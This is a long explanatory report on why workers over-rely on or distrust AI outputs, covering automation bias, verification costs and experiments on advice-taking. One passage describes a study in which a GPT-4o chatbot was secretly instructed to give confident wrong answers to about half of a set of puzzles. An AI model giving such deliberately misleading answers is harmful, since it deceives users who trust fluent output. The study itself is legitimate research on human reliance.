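# Trust in AI outputs at work: why staff stop checking them, why others stop believing them, and what follows

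## Trust, reliance and checking when staff work with AI

When staff work with AI, someone has to decide whether each output is good enough to act on. Most research on this decision comes from human factors, the branch of psychology and engineering that studies how people operate machines. This research began with autopilots and control rooms, long before offices used language models. Researchers describe two opposite failures, in which people either act on a machine's wrong answers without checking them or ignore its right answers and redo the work. Either failure can be expensive, and a firm can have both at once.

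A hypothetical regional bank uses generative AI to draft its credit summaries. A packaging company has applied for a £2 million loan. The tool processes the company's accounts and writes a four-page summary that ends by recommending the loan. Ruth, an analyst, reads the summary, signs it and sends it to the credit committee. The summary gives interest cover (operating profit divided by interest due) as 3.1, above the bank's minimum of 2.5. But the tool divided last year's profit, £930,000, by this year's interest, £300,000. This year's profit was only £630,000, so the true figure is 2.1 and the application fails the bank's test. The summary also omits a note on page 41 of the accounts, in which the directors admit that the company broke the terms of an existing loan.

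Ruth's signature shows that she relied on the draft. Reliance is acting on an AI output, whatever one feels about it. Trust is the expectation that an AI output will be good enough to act on, and her signature is poor evidence of that. She may have thought the tool was excellent, or she may have thought it was mediocre and signed because she had eleven more files to clear by Friday.

### Trust, doubt and what people do

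AI researchers still use the distinction between trust and reliance from Lee and See's (2004) *Trust in automation*, a review of work on trust between people and trust in machines. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or mechanical, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, and the attitude shapes the intention to rely on the machine, but people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator who trusts the automation may still not use it because there is no time to switch it on, or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

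People may also have to rely on a system they have little trust in, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. So a manager will learn little about how many bad summaries reach the committee by asking analysts how much they trust the tool.

Doubt is just as loosely connected to action. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) argue that existing studies often conflate scepticism, verification and reliance, which they treat separately. Scepticism is recognising that a response may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is comparing it with a source, a calculation or one's own work to find out whether it is right. People can be sceptical without verifying, or verify without being sceptical, and neither determines what they then do with the response.

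Ruth might half-notice that 3.1 looks high for a packaging company, glance at the clock and sign anyway. She would then be sceptical of the figure but rely on it without verifying it. Or she might open the accounts, find £930,000 on the correct page but in the previous year's column, and tick the figure off. She would then have tried to verify it and failed, which Blanchard and colleagues want researchers to record separately from successful verification. Her colleague Daniel has decided that the tool makes things up and deletes its drafts unread, so he is very sceptical but verifies nothing.

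Blanchard and colleagues also describe two ways scepticism can start. Something in the response may look off, such as a contradiction or an implausible number. Or the reader may know that a certain kind of content, such as policy terms or citations, tends to go wrong or carries high stakes, and so checks it even when it looks fine. An interest cover of 3.1 is an ordinary number, so it may not strike Ruth as odd. In that case, she would catch an error in it only if she had a habit of checking ratios.

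To verify the draft, Ruth has to check it against something outside the output. Rereading it, however carefully, is not enough, and neither is asking the tool whether it is sure. The time and effort that checking takes is called the verification burden. If tracing every figure takes Ruth seventy minutes, and writing the summary herself would take ninety, the tool has saved her only twenty minutes.

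### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

The usual names for the two failures, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of research on how people use automation. They define use as operators voluntarily turning automation on or off. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. The word does not imply bad intent. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the benefits.

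According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms commonly cause disuse, and designers produce more of them when they ignore how rare the thing they want to detect is. Suppose one loan application in a thousand contains a forged document, and the bank's software flags every forgery but also one honest application in a hundred. For every thousand applications, it will raise about eleven alarms, ten of them false. Staff who learn to ignore the alarm are responding sensibly to what they see, but they will miss the forgery.

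Lee and See link trust to both failures. Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is on the task. Overtrust exceeds what the system can do and leads to misuse; distrust falls short of it and leads to disuse. Trust that is right on average is not enough, so their account has two further parts.

Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. If the bank's tool is right 99 times in 100 on company history and 80 times in 100 on financial ratios, and Ruth trusts it about equally on both, her resolution is poor even if her general opinion of the tool is fair. Trust has functional specificity when it attaches to particular functions of a system rather than the whole, and temporal specificity when it changes as the system's capability changes. Much of what people loosely call too much trust in AI is probably a lack of resolution or specificity, where someone applies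 a reasonable overall opinion of the tool to a task it does less well.

### Right or wrong, accepted or rejected

Crossing the quality of an output with what staff do about it gives four cases.

| | Staff accept the output | Staff reject, ignore or redo it |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The output is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

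The table is useful but slightly misleading. Fok and Weld (2023) object in *In Search of Verifiability* that it classifies reliance in hindsight. Two loan applications can be identical on paper and get the same favourable forecast from software, yet one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the table, accepting the forecast was appropriate in the first case and over-reliance in the second, though nobody could have told the applications apart. Fok and Weld prefer to judge the strategy, calling reliance appropriate when the AI is expected to do the task better than the person.

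That is fairer, but it covers only accepting and rejecting, and an analyst can also check. In an office, over-reliance is therefore better defined as acting on wrong outputs that a reasonable check would have caught. Ruth's 3.1 qualifies because the right figure was in the accounts, but a sound forecast about a borrower whose factory later burns down does not. Under-reliance is ignoring or redoing correct outputs, including any of Daniel's deleted drafts that were sound.

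The table also doesn't show why people accepted or rejected an output. Raees and Papangelis set out a longer version that adds what the person had decided before seeing the AI's answer, which makes eight cases instead of four. If Ruth had already worked out 2.1 and then replaced it with the draft's 3.1, the bank lost a correct answer because of the tool. If she had the right figure and the draft matched it, her acceptance shows very little about reliance, since she would have written the same thing alone. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, similarly object that a measure of behaviour gives the same score to a user who accepts a correct output after examining the evidence and one who accepts it because the interface encouraged deference, even though the second user would defer in the same way to a wrong output.

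*Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) raises a more radical objection, arguing that reliance on generative AI is a repertoire of different behaviours and not a quantity to calibrate against accuracy. That makes sense for essays, where the worry is what the student learns. In a bank, an interest cover figure of 2.1 is either right or wrong, and the table works well enough if it is applied to each claim in the draft rather than to the four pages as a whole.

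Even then, one kind of mistake fits the table badly. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's answer over other evidence, including one's own judgment. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, takes its formal definition of the bias from Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who say automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka names two errors that can result. A commission error is following wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

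Ruth made a commission error when she passed on the 3.1, and an omission error when she missed the broken loan terms on page 41. The omission error is harder to guard against. She could check every sentence of the draft against the accounts, find them all correct, and still miss the broken terms, because the draft doesn't mention them. To find them she would have to read the accounts herself, which is the work the tool was meant to save her.

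Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that is usually right, and it makes that reading less likely. After two hundred good drafts, Ruth may stop opening the accounts. This differs from giving the machine's answer too much weight, because she has not looked at any other evidence to weigh against it.

### Why generative output is hard to check

Banks used software to judge borrowers long before language models existed. A traditional credit score is a single number on a known scale. The same inputs give the same score, and the bank can compare past scores with later defaults to learn how often the model errs. Lee and See say people base their trust in automation on information about its performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A bank can learn a good deal about a scoring model's performance and process, but this information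 is harder to get for generative AI.

Karnatak and colleagues contrast the bounded predictions and classifications of many earlier systems with open-ended claims, summaries and analyses, which people treat much like testimony from another person. Readers take fluent, confident prose as a sign of credibility, whether or not the content is credible. This sign is somewhat useful when a person wrote the text, since a junior analyst who has mixed up two years' accounts will often write a confused paragraph about them. A language model can write an equally polished paragraph whether its figures are right or wrong.

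Generative tools give reasons with their recommendations, but these explanations may not help. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* notes that a fluent explanation can raise credibility even when the reasoning is weak. Source references are better because they give the reader somewhere to look, but Karnatak and colleagues insist that the user must also be able to tell whether the source supports the specific claim. A link from Ruth's draft to the profit and loss account would take the reader to a page with both years' figures side by side.

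The errors are also hard to predict. Karnatak and colleagues describe them as uneven and dependent on context, with models doing impressively on one task and failing on a similar one, so a professional may not know when the system has started to fail. A given tool may well go wrong in regular ways, but a reader cannot see the pattern from one draft. Twenty correct ratios are weak grounds for trusting the next if it depends on a table with a different layout.

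It also matters which system the bank is testing. Many firms rent a closed model, which runs on the developer's servers and which customers use through a programming interface. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, list two known hazards of research on such models. The models change behind the interface, and their outputs can differ from one run to the next even at "temperature zero", the setting that should remove randomness. Both hazards also affect office work. Ruth and Daniel can submit the same accounts and get different drafts, and trust that matched the tool's reliability in March may no longer match it in June, even if nobody at the bank has changed a setting.

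### What AI governance consists of

In a firm, AI governance means the rules on who may use AI for what, who owns the result, what staff must check and what they must record. The bank's rules might fill a few pages. Analysts may use the tool for summaries but not for the lending decision. The analyst who signs a summary owns it and has what researchers call monitoring accountability, a named person's duty to check an output and justify approving it. Staff must check every ratio against the accounts, and the file must show which model version produced the draft, who checked it and what they changed.

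Without the records, nobody can tell whether the checking works. Suppose the tool drafts 200 summaries in a quarter and 20 contain a serious error. Analysts sign all 200 but check only 100. Those 100 include ten of the faulty summaries, and the analysts find six. Their catch rate, the share of the wrong outputs they check that they identify as wrong, is 60 per cent. The four they miss and the ten they never check are all signed off. If the committee acts on them all, the bank has fourteen escaped errors, which are wrong outputs that pass review and that somebody then acts on. A bank that reports only the catch rate will look a good deal safer than it is. It cannot calculate even that rate unless somebody rechecks a sample for errors the analysts missed.

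Parasuraman and Riley used a fourth term, abuse, for automation that designers build and managers install without due regard for its effect on human performance. They argued that it can promote both misuse and disuse. At the bank, this might happen if management buys the tool, halves the time allowed for each file and gives no guidance on what to check. Ruth copes by signing files with too little checking. Daniel, who found a bad mistake in the tool's output in its first month, copes by writing everything himself. This may be algorithm aversion, which means avoiding an algorithm, often after seeing it err, even where it does better than people. Why do some staff check the tool too little while others, with the same manager and software, trust it too little?

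## How a worker decides whether to check an AI output

Many employees admit to doing what Ruth did. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, with partial funding from the accounting firm KPMG. The sample included 32,352 workers, according to *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025). Of those who use AI at work, 66 per cent said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56 per cent said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

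Their employers had often given them little guidance. Only 34 per cent of employees said their organisation had a policy guiding the use of generative AI, and another 6 per cent said it banned the technology. Some 41 per cent said it had neither, and 19 per cent didn't know. Just 47 per cent had any training or education in AI. Lockey and Gillespie report that trained employees make fewer errors, though people who take courses may already have been more careful.

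Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, seem to have found the opposite. In May 2025 they asked 1,503 US adults to write, in their own words, whether they check generative AI output. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75 per cent said they check at least sometimes and 24 per cent said they rarely or never do.

The two results are compatible, and most people seem to check some outputs and let others through. The 66 per cent includes everyone who has ever skipped a check, and the 75 per cent includes everyone who sometimes makes one, so someone who checks nine outputs in ten belongs in both groups. If the same people had answered both surveys, at least 41 per cent would have to be in both groups, since 66 and 75 add up to 141. The samples were quite different, and Kelley and colleagues asked about private as well as office use.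 But Gillespie and colleagues also found that about half of employees say they regularly engage critically with AI at work, for example by verifying its output before using it.

Newer surveys give similar results, although software and staffing vendors produced most of them. Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder, reports that 35 per cent of workers rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. It surveyed just over 1,000 employed US adults in April 2026, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026). In August, the software company WalkMe published a survey of 2,037 working US adults, 90 per cent of whom felt confident using AI, according to Fortune (2026). Yet in a survey by another vendor, Connext, covered by HR Dive, only 37 per cent said that AI is right without fixes most of the time. All these figures are self-reported, and Gillespie and colleagues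 suspect that respondents understate their carelessness even in anonymous surveys.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an AI output has a probability *p* of being wrong. If it is wrong, a check will find the error with probability *d*. An error that nobody finds costs *L*, and the check itself costs *c*. Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, the firm pays *c* and still expects to lose *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* through errors that the check misses. So the check is worth making when

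*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose 2 per cent of outputs are wrong, a check finds 60 per cent of errors, and an undetected error costs $500. A check is then worth 2% × 60% × $500 = $6. If it takes $4 of someone's time, it is worthwhile for the firm. Checking a thousand outputs would cost $4,000 and save $6,000 by catching 12 of the 20 errors.

If the worker bears only a tenth of the loss, perhaps as an awkward meeting or an evening spent on repairs, the check is worth $0.60 to her. It still costs her $4 of time if her deadlines stay the same, so she skips it. On these numbers, checking is worthwhile for the firm once more than 1.3 per cent of outputs are wrong, but for her only above 13 per cent. Between those rates, the firm wants checks that she has no selfish reason to make.

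The firm doesn't always benefit from more checking. If the error rate falls to 1 per cent, a check is worth only $3 but still costs $4, so checking every item loses money.

Checking is clearly worthwhile for Ruth's bank. One summary in ten contains a serious error, and analysts who check find 60 per cent of the faulty ones. If an hour of Ruth's time costs the bank £60, her seventy-minute check costs £70. That is worth spending if an undetected error would cost the bank more than about £1,170, and an error on this £2 million loan could cost far more. But Ruth has eleven more files to clear by Friday, and checking them all would take nearly thirteen hours, which she would have to work in the evenings unless her manager freed up the time.

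In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the information company Wolters Kluwer reports asking 230 US bank professionals which human factor most threatened their AI safety framework. Automation bias came first with 34 per cent, and misaligned incentives came second with 27 per cent. The two answers may partly describe the same behaviour, since Elaine Duffus, a consultant at the company, says that people with an incentive to speed through a process will probably defer to the AI.

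The reasons that Kelley and colleagues collected fit the rule rather well, though few workers actually do the calculation. Some respondents don't check because the AI is usually right (a low *p*), they use it only for unimportant things (a low *L*), or checking defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time (a high *c*). Others check because a client will see the work, a mistake would make them look stupid, or company policy requires it, all of which give the worker a larger share of the loss.

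None of the reasons Kelley and colleagues list corresponds to *d*, the chance that the check will work. This is a serious gap, because what people call checking varies widely. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 of researchers' accounts of how they had judged a piece of AI-written code. In 53 per cent of the accounts the researcher ran the code, but only 3 per cent mentioned automated tests and 2 per cent mentioned review by another person. Running code shows whether it crashes, but can miss a wrong calculation, such as dividing last year's profit by this year's interest.

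The researchers' confidence in their own checking was not reliably related to the methods they used, but it was related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves. People may therefore decide whether to check with a poor idea of *d*, and a worker who believes that a quick read finds most errors will think she has checked when she has barely started. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, 11 per cent of respondents said they check when a result looks suspicious. That would not have helped Ruth, because an interest cover of 3.1 did not look suspicious.

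Workers also have to guess *p*, and experience can mislead them. One of Kelley and colleagues' respondents checked at first but grew more trusting after long use. If a worker's checks find 60 per cent of errors and she uses the tool that is wrong 2 per cent of the time, there is a 55 per cent chance that she will find no errors in fifty checks. She could easily conclude that the tool is close to perfect.

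### The verification burden

Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, argues in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026, republished by the Kansas Press Association in November) that the burden of verification consists of mental effort and lost motivation as well as time. The $4 in the example makes that burden look like a small, fixed charge.

The mental effort of checking comes partly from not knowing when to stop. People generally know when their own writing is finished or good enough, but when checking they don't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like. Feigh adds that the burden grows when AI helps people produce work they lack the skill to evaluate. In one study she cites, seeing the AI's reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones, so *d* may be lowest where people most need it to be high.

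A worker who finds an error also has to correct the draft and check it again. If a correction costs *f*, the check is worthwhile only when *p* × *d* × (*L* − *f*) is more than *c*. In the example above, a $100 correction lowers the value of the check from $6 to $4.80, which is still more than the check costs, but a $200 correction lowers it to $3.60, which is not. Feigh also cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake they had found if the fix took more work. An error that is found but not fixed counts as a catch in the firm's records, but the firm still suffers the loss.

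It is hard to stay motivated to check AI outputs because most checks find no errors. Drafting a page leaves a worker with a visible result, but an hour spent confirming that a page is right produces nothing new to show. That hour can feel wasted even if the firm calculates that the check was worthwhile.

People can also misjudge how long their work takes with AI. Feigh describes a randomised trial in which experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. They used tools from early 2025, so the 19 per cent figure is out of date, but people may be no better now at estimating how long they spend checking and fixing AI outputs.

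Patrick Hall, the chief AI officer at George Washington University's business school, gave American Banker a more extreme example. Suppose an AI agent prepares a set of loan documents in three minutes and a person then spends eleven hours verifying them. A person could have produced the documents faster without the agent. Hall points out that firms are under commercial pressure to talk about the three minutes and leave out the eleven hours of checking.

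In Hall's example, the mistake was probably to use the agent at all. Once the documents exist, spending eleven hours checking them may well be worthwhile to avoid a bad loan. But before using the agent, the firm should have compared the total time for drafting, checking and corrections, and the errors that would still escape, with the time and errors involved in doing the work by hand. A manager who counts only the agent's three minutes will set deadlines that leave no time for checking. Gillespie and colleagues found that employees under more strain also reported more complacent use of AI, with a moderate correlation of 0.31. This is consistent with strain stopping people from checking, but doesn't prove it.

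### Better AI and less effort

If workers weigh up checks in roughly this way, they should put less effort into checking as their tools improve. Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models this idea and tests it on recruiters.

The model is a special case of the rule above. A recruiter gains 1 from a correct decision about a candidate and 0 from a wrong one. She can follow the AI's advice, or she can make an effort that reduces her payoff by *C* and always leads her to the right decision, so *d* and *L* are both 1. She makes the effort only if the chance of error from following the advice is greater than *C*.

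Suppose *C* is 0.10. If the AI's advice on a CV has a 12 per cent chance of being wrong, she studies the CV and gets it right. If a better AI reduces that chance to 8 per cent, she follows the advice and is wrong on 8 in 100 such CVs, so her decisions get worse even though the AI has improved. Her choice is reasonable, since she avoids an effort worth 0.10 by taking a risk worth 0.08. Her employer loses out because it cares about the errors and not about her effort.

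For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through an online platform, at their usual hourly rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each judged 44 applications for a software engineering job and had to pick the candidates whose mathematical ability was above a certain level. The applications used data from an international OECD survey of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew each candidate's true score. Some recruiters worked alone. Others received advice from an AI that was right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent, or always, and they knew roughly how accurate their AI was. The first 12 applications were practice rounds with feedback, four without AI and eight with whatever advice the recruiter's group received. Only the remaining 32 counted.

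The table gives the main estimates. For the groups with AI, each figure in the last two columns is the average for recruiters who worked alone plus the estimated effect of the AI.

| AI advice | AI's accuracy alone | Advice followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| Better AI | 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
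| Perfect AI | 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the better AI followed its advice more often and spent about eleven seconds less on each application than those with the weaker AI. This supports the idea that people try less hard when their AI is better. But recruiters with the better AI spent barely less time than those with no AI, whereas the model predicts that people without useful advice work hardest. Perhaps the weaker AI added time because recruiters had to decide what to do about advice they doubted. The number of times recruiters clicked for more information about a candidate did not differ reliably between the groups.

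The evidence that better AI led to worse decisions is much weaker. The two groups differed by only about one percentage point in yes-or-no accuracy, which could easily be due to chance. Recruiters with the weaker AI did more clearly better on a ten-point scale that also took account of their confidence, but even that result was of borderline statistical significance. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a recent retrospective on the experiment, calls the results "clear and striking", which is too strong for the accuracy finding.

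Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy finding would replicate. The recruiters read descriptions of their AI that differed by only a few words and a number, such as "very well" instead of "well" and 85 per cent instead of 75. Collins can't tell which of these differences mattered, if any did. He is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort, which are the ones relevant to whether people check.

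### The case for checking less

Collins also concludes from the same numbers that recruiters should be taken out of simple predictions like these altogether. The better AI was right 85 per cent of the time, but recruiters who used it were right only 74 per cent of the time, so the decisions would have been better if the AI had made them alone.

The recruiters with the perfect AI were told that its recommendations had been right more than 99 per cent of the time, but they still overrode about 15 per cent of them, and every override was a mistake. Recruiters with more hiring experience gained less from the perfect AI than novices did, apparently because they were more inclined to rely on their own judgment.

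*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than people alone when people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments were done before mid-2023 and so predate current language models, but stronger models should make the AI the better of the two more often.

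A check can also introduce errors, which the decision rule ignores. Suppose the checker spoils one in every 200 correct outputs. With a 2 per cent error rate and a $500 loss per error, this costs about $2.45 per check. That reduces the value of the check from $6 to $3.55, which is less than the $4 it costs.

This argument for checking less is strong where a check amounts to a second opinion from a weaker judge, and much weaker where the worker can compare the output with a reliable source. The recruiters had no way to look up a candidate's mathematics score. They could only read the CV and guess, and without AI they were right 72 per cent of the time. Replacing the judgment of an AI that is right 85 per cent of the time with guesses like these will usually make things worse. Ruth, by contrast, can look up this year's profit in the accounts. If she compares the draft with the right column,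 she will rarely turn a correct figure into a wrong one.

Better models lower *p*, which makes every check worth less in both situations. They may also lower *d*. Feigh compares checking to airport security, where screeners miss unusual threats more often than common ones, and Hall says that people's brains "tune out" when they check something every day and never find a fault. If the error rate in the example fell from 2 to 1 per cent and the chance of finding an error fell from 60 to 40 per cent, the value of a check would drop from $6 to $2. Telling staff to try harder may not help much. Leigh Coney, a consultant also quoted by American Banker, argues that people who try to stay vigilant over every output exhaust themselves and then make more errors.

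A firm should still check some outputs, because errors are seldom spread evenly and a check that doesn't pay on average may pay on the risky items. Suppose 1 per cent of outputs are wrong, and half of the errors are in the fifth of outputs that contain financial ratios. The error rate among those outputs is 2.5 per cent, so a check on one of them is worth $7.50. A check on any of the others is worth less than $2. The firm should check the outputs that contain ratios and leave most of the others unchecked.

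The loss from an error can also grow while the error rate falls. If a firm trusts a better model with larger loans, *L* may rise by a larger factor than *p* falls. A firm that stops checking entirely also cannot learn that *p* has risen again, for instance after the developer changes the model. This is one reason to keep checking a random sample even when no single check would save more than it costs.

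## Why people accept AI outputs that are wrong

People let errors through by skipping checks, but they also accept wrong AI outputs after reading and thinking about them. Suppose Ruth does stop at the interest cover of 3.1 and wonders whether it is right. She already has the figure, a paragraph explaining it and a recommendation in front of her, and her thinking starts from those rather than from the accounts.

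### Ready answers and fluent wording

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgments to shift toward a number or an answer they saw before forming their own view. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1974 with a wheel of fortune they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then what the percentage was. The median answer was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65.

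An AI output is a more reasonable anchor than a wheel because it usually contains some information, which also makes it harder to ignore. *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing* gives the example of a teacher who sees the score "AI content: 87%" before assessing an essay in detail. Early advice may also change what people look for. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, an experiment with trainee teachers, suggests that such advice draws their attention to some details of a case and away from others. Ruth ends up asking whether 3.1 looks plausible instead of what this year's profit was, and many wrong figures would pass that check.

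People sometimes follow wrong advice even when they can see the right answer for themselves. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples of dark and light cells. A simulated AI gave wrong recommendations on the samples with 60 per cent dark cells. People working alone got 4 per cent of those samples wrong, while people with the AI got 32 to 35 per cent wrong. Anchoring may explain part of the difference, but some participants may also have assumed that the system had information they didn't.

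Fluent wording also makes wrong answers more persuasive. Psychologists call the ease of taking in information "fluency", and people tend to treat it as a sign of truth. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were somewhat more likely to judge the easy-to-read statements true. A chatbot's prose is easy to read and lacks the hesitations that might put a reader on guard. Steven Shaw, a researcher at the Wharton School, says in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) that AI "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt" and rarely treats a subject as outside its area.

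The arguments that chatbots make may persuade people more than the label "AI" does, although the evidence comes from experiments with very different tasks. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people 30 hard questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five of the questions with an adviser who argued for a particular answer. A conversation with an AI adviser was much more persuasive than a bare message naming the answer. People also trusted AI advisers more often than human ones (83 against 65 per cent). But Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment that gave physicians identical wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

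### Long watches and rare errors

Research on declining attention began during the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines late in a watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank clock face in equal steps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed noticeably more of the double jumps after the first half-hour of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, uses the term more loosely, for clinicians who become less vigilant because an AI model rarely makes errors.

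Mackworth's finding probably applies best to staff who watch a stream of outputs go past, such as chatbot replies to customers, and have to step in when one is wrong. It applies less directly to document review, because Ruth can reread a page as often as she likes, while Mackworth's watchers had only a moment to notice each jump.

Rare errors are hard to catch even in a short session. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. This rise in misses when targets are rare is called the low-prevalence effect.

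Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 AI outputs and misses errors at the same rates. If half of the outputs are wrong, she misses 35 of the 500 errors (7 per cent). If 1 per cent are wrong, she misses three of the ten errors (30 per cent). The more accurate tool makes one-fiftieth as many errors, but the number she misses falls only to about one-twelfth.

People accept wrong outputs partly because they sensibly demand stronger evidence of a rare event. For example, an odd-looking ratio might appear in 80 per cent of faulty loan summaries and 10 per cent of sound ones. If half of all summaries are faulty, eight out of nine odd ratios come from a faulty summary, but if only one summary in a hundred is faulty, about one in thirteen does. A reviewer who has investigated a dozen odd ratios and found no errors will start to let them pass.

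*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that as targets became rarer, people who label data for AI systems missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. In one condition, where 10 per cent of items were targets, individuals missed more than half of them, and pooling more judgments raised the miss rate. If three reviewers each miss 60 per cent of errors independently and the majority decides, the group misses 65 per cent. Rarity should matter less when a reviewer compares every ratio with the accounts, because she then looks whether or not she suspects an error.

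### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured how often people accept wrong answers from a chatbot. In three experiments, 1,372 participants each tried to solve seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

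Participants could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

In Study 1, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot. Those working alone solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0 per cent when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. They rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, 11.7 points higher than people working alone, but their overall accuracy was only about five points higher, so they were more overconfident. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not reliably less confident.

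People who write about the paper quote two figures for how often participants accepted the chatbot's wrong answers. The 79.8 per cent figure comes from Study 1 and counts only the puzzles on which people opened the chat and got wrong advice. The 73.2 per cent figure pools all three studies, including groups that had a time limit and a group that received payment and feedback. The last group accepted far fewer wrong answers, which lowers the average. Neither figure applies to everyone who had access to the chatbot, because participants left the chat closed on nearly half of the puzzles.

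The chatbot misled people less often than four times out of five, because it gave the tempting wrong answer, which many of them would have reached alone. Accuracy fell from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent, about 14 points, across all puzzles with wrong advice, and people opened the chat on 52.8 per cent of those puzzles. If the chatbot affected only people who opened it, wrong advice made them miss a puzzle they would otherwise have got right in about 27 of every 100 consultations. In most of the other cases where they accepted a wrong answer, they would probably have got the puzzle wrong anyway.

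Shaw and Nave call the acceptance of wrong advice "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people use a tool but still reason for themselves. However, their experiments recorded participants' answers and not their reasoning, so someone who accepted a wrong answer counts as having surrendered even if they worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing.

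In Study 2, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In Study 3, some received 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they were right.

| Condition | Puzzles solved without the chatbot | Wrong advice accepted after opening the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 79.8% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 74.6% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 72.3% |
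| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 80.0% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 57.7% |

Time pressure made people worse at the puzzles but hardly changed how often they accepted wrong advice. However, in the pooled analysis, the share of cases in which people rejected a wrong answer and found the right one fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6 per cent. A reviewer in a hurry may suspect an error but not have time to find it.

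Payment and feedback together more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong advice, from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent. People also followed right advice slightly more often, so they weren't just rejecting more advice of every kind. But wrong advice still lowered the paid group's success rate, from 64.2 per cent without a chatbot to 45.5 per cent on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong.

Study 3 can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Jones and colleagues tested feedback separately and found that people needed it to tell good assistants from bad ones. With feedback, assistants that had always been right persuaded people 67 per cent of the time, and assistants that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 per cent of the time. Without it, the figures were 38 per cent for the good assistants and 48 per cent for the bad ones. People relied heavily on the assistants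 from the start, rather than slowly learning to trust the good ones, and did so less only when they saw evidence of errors.

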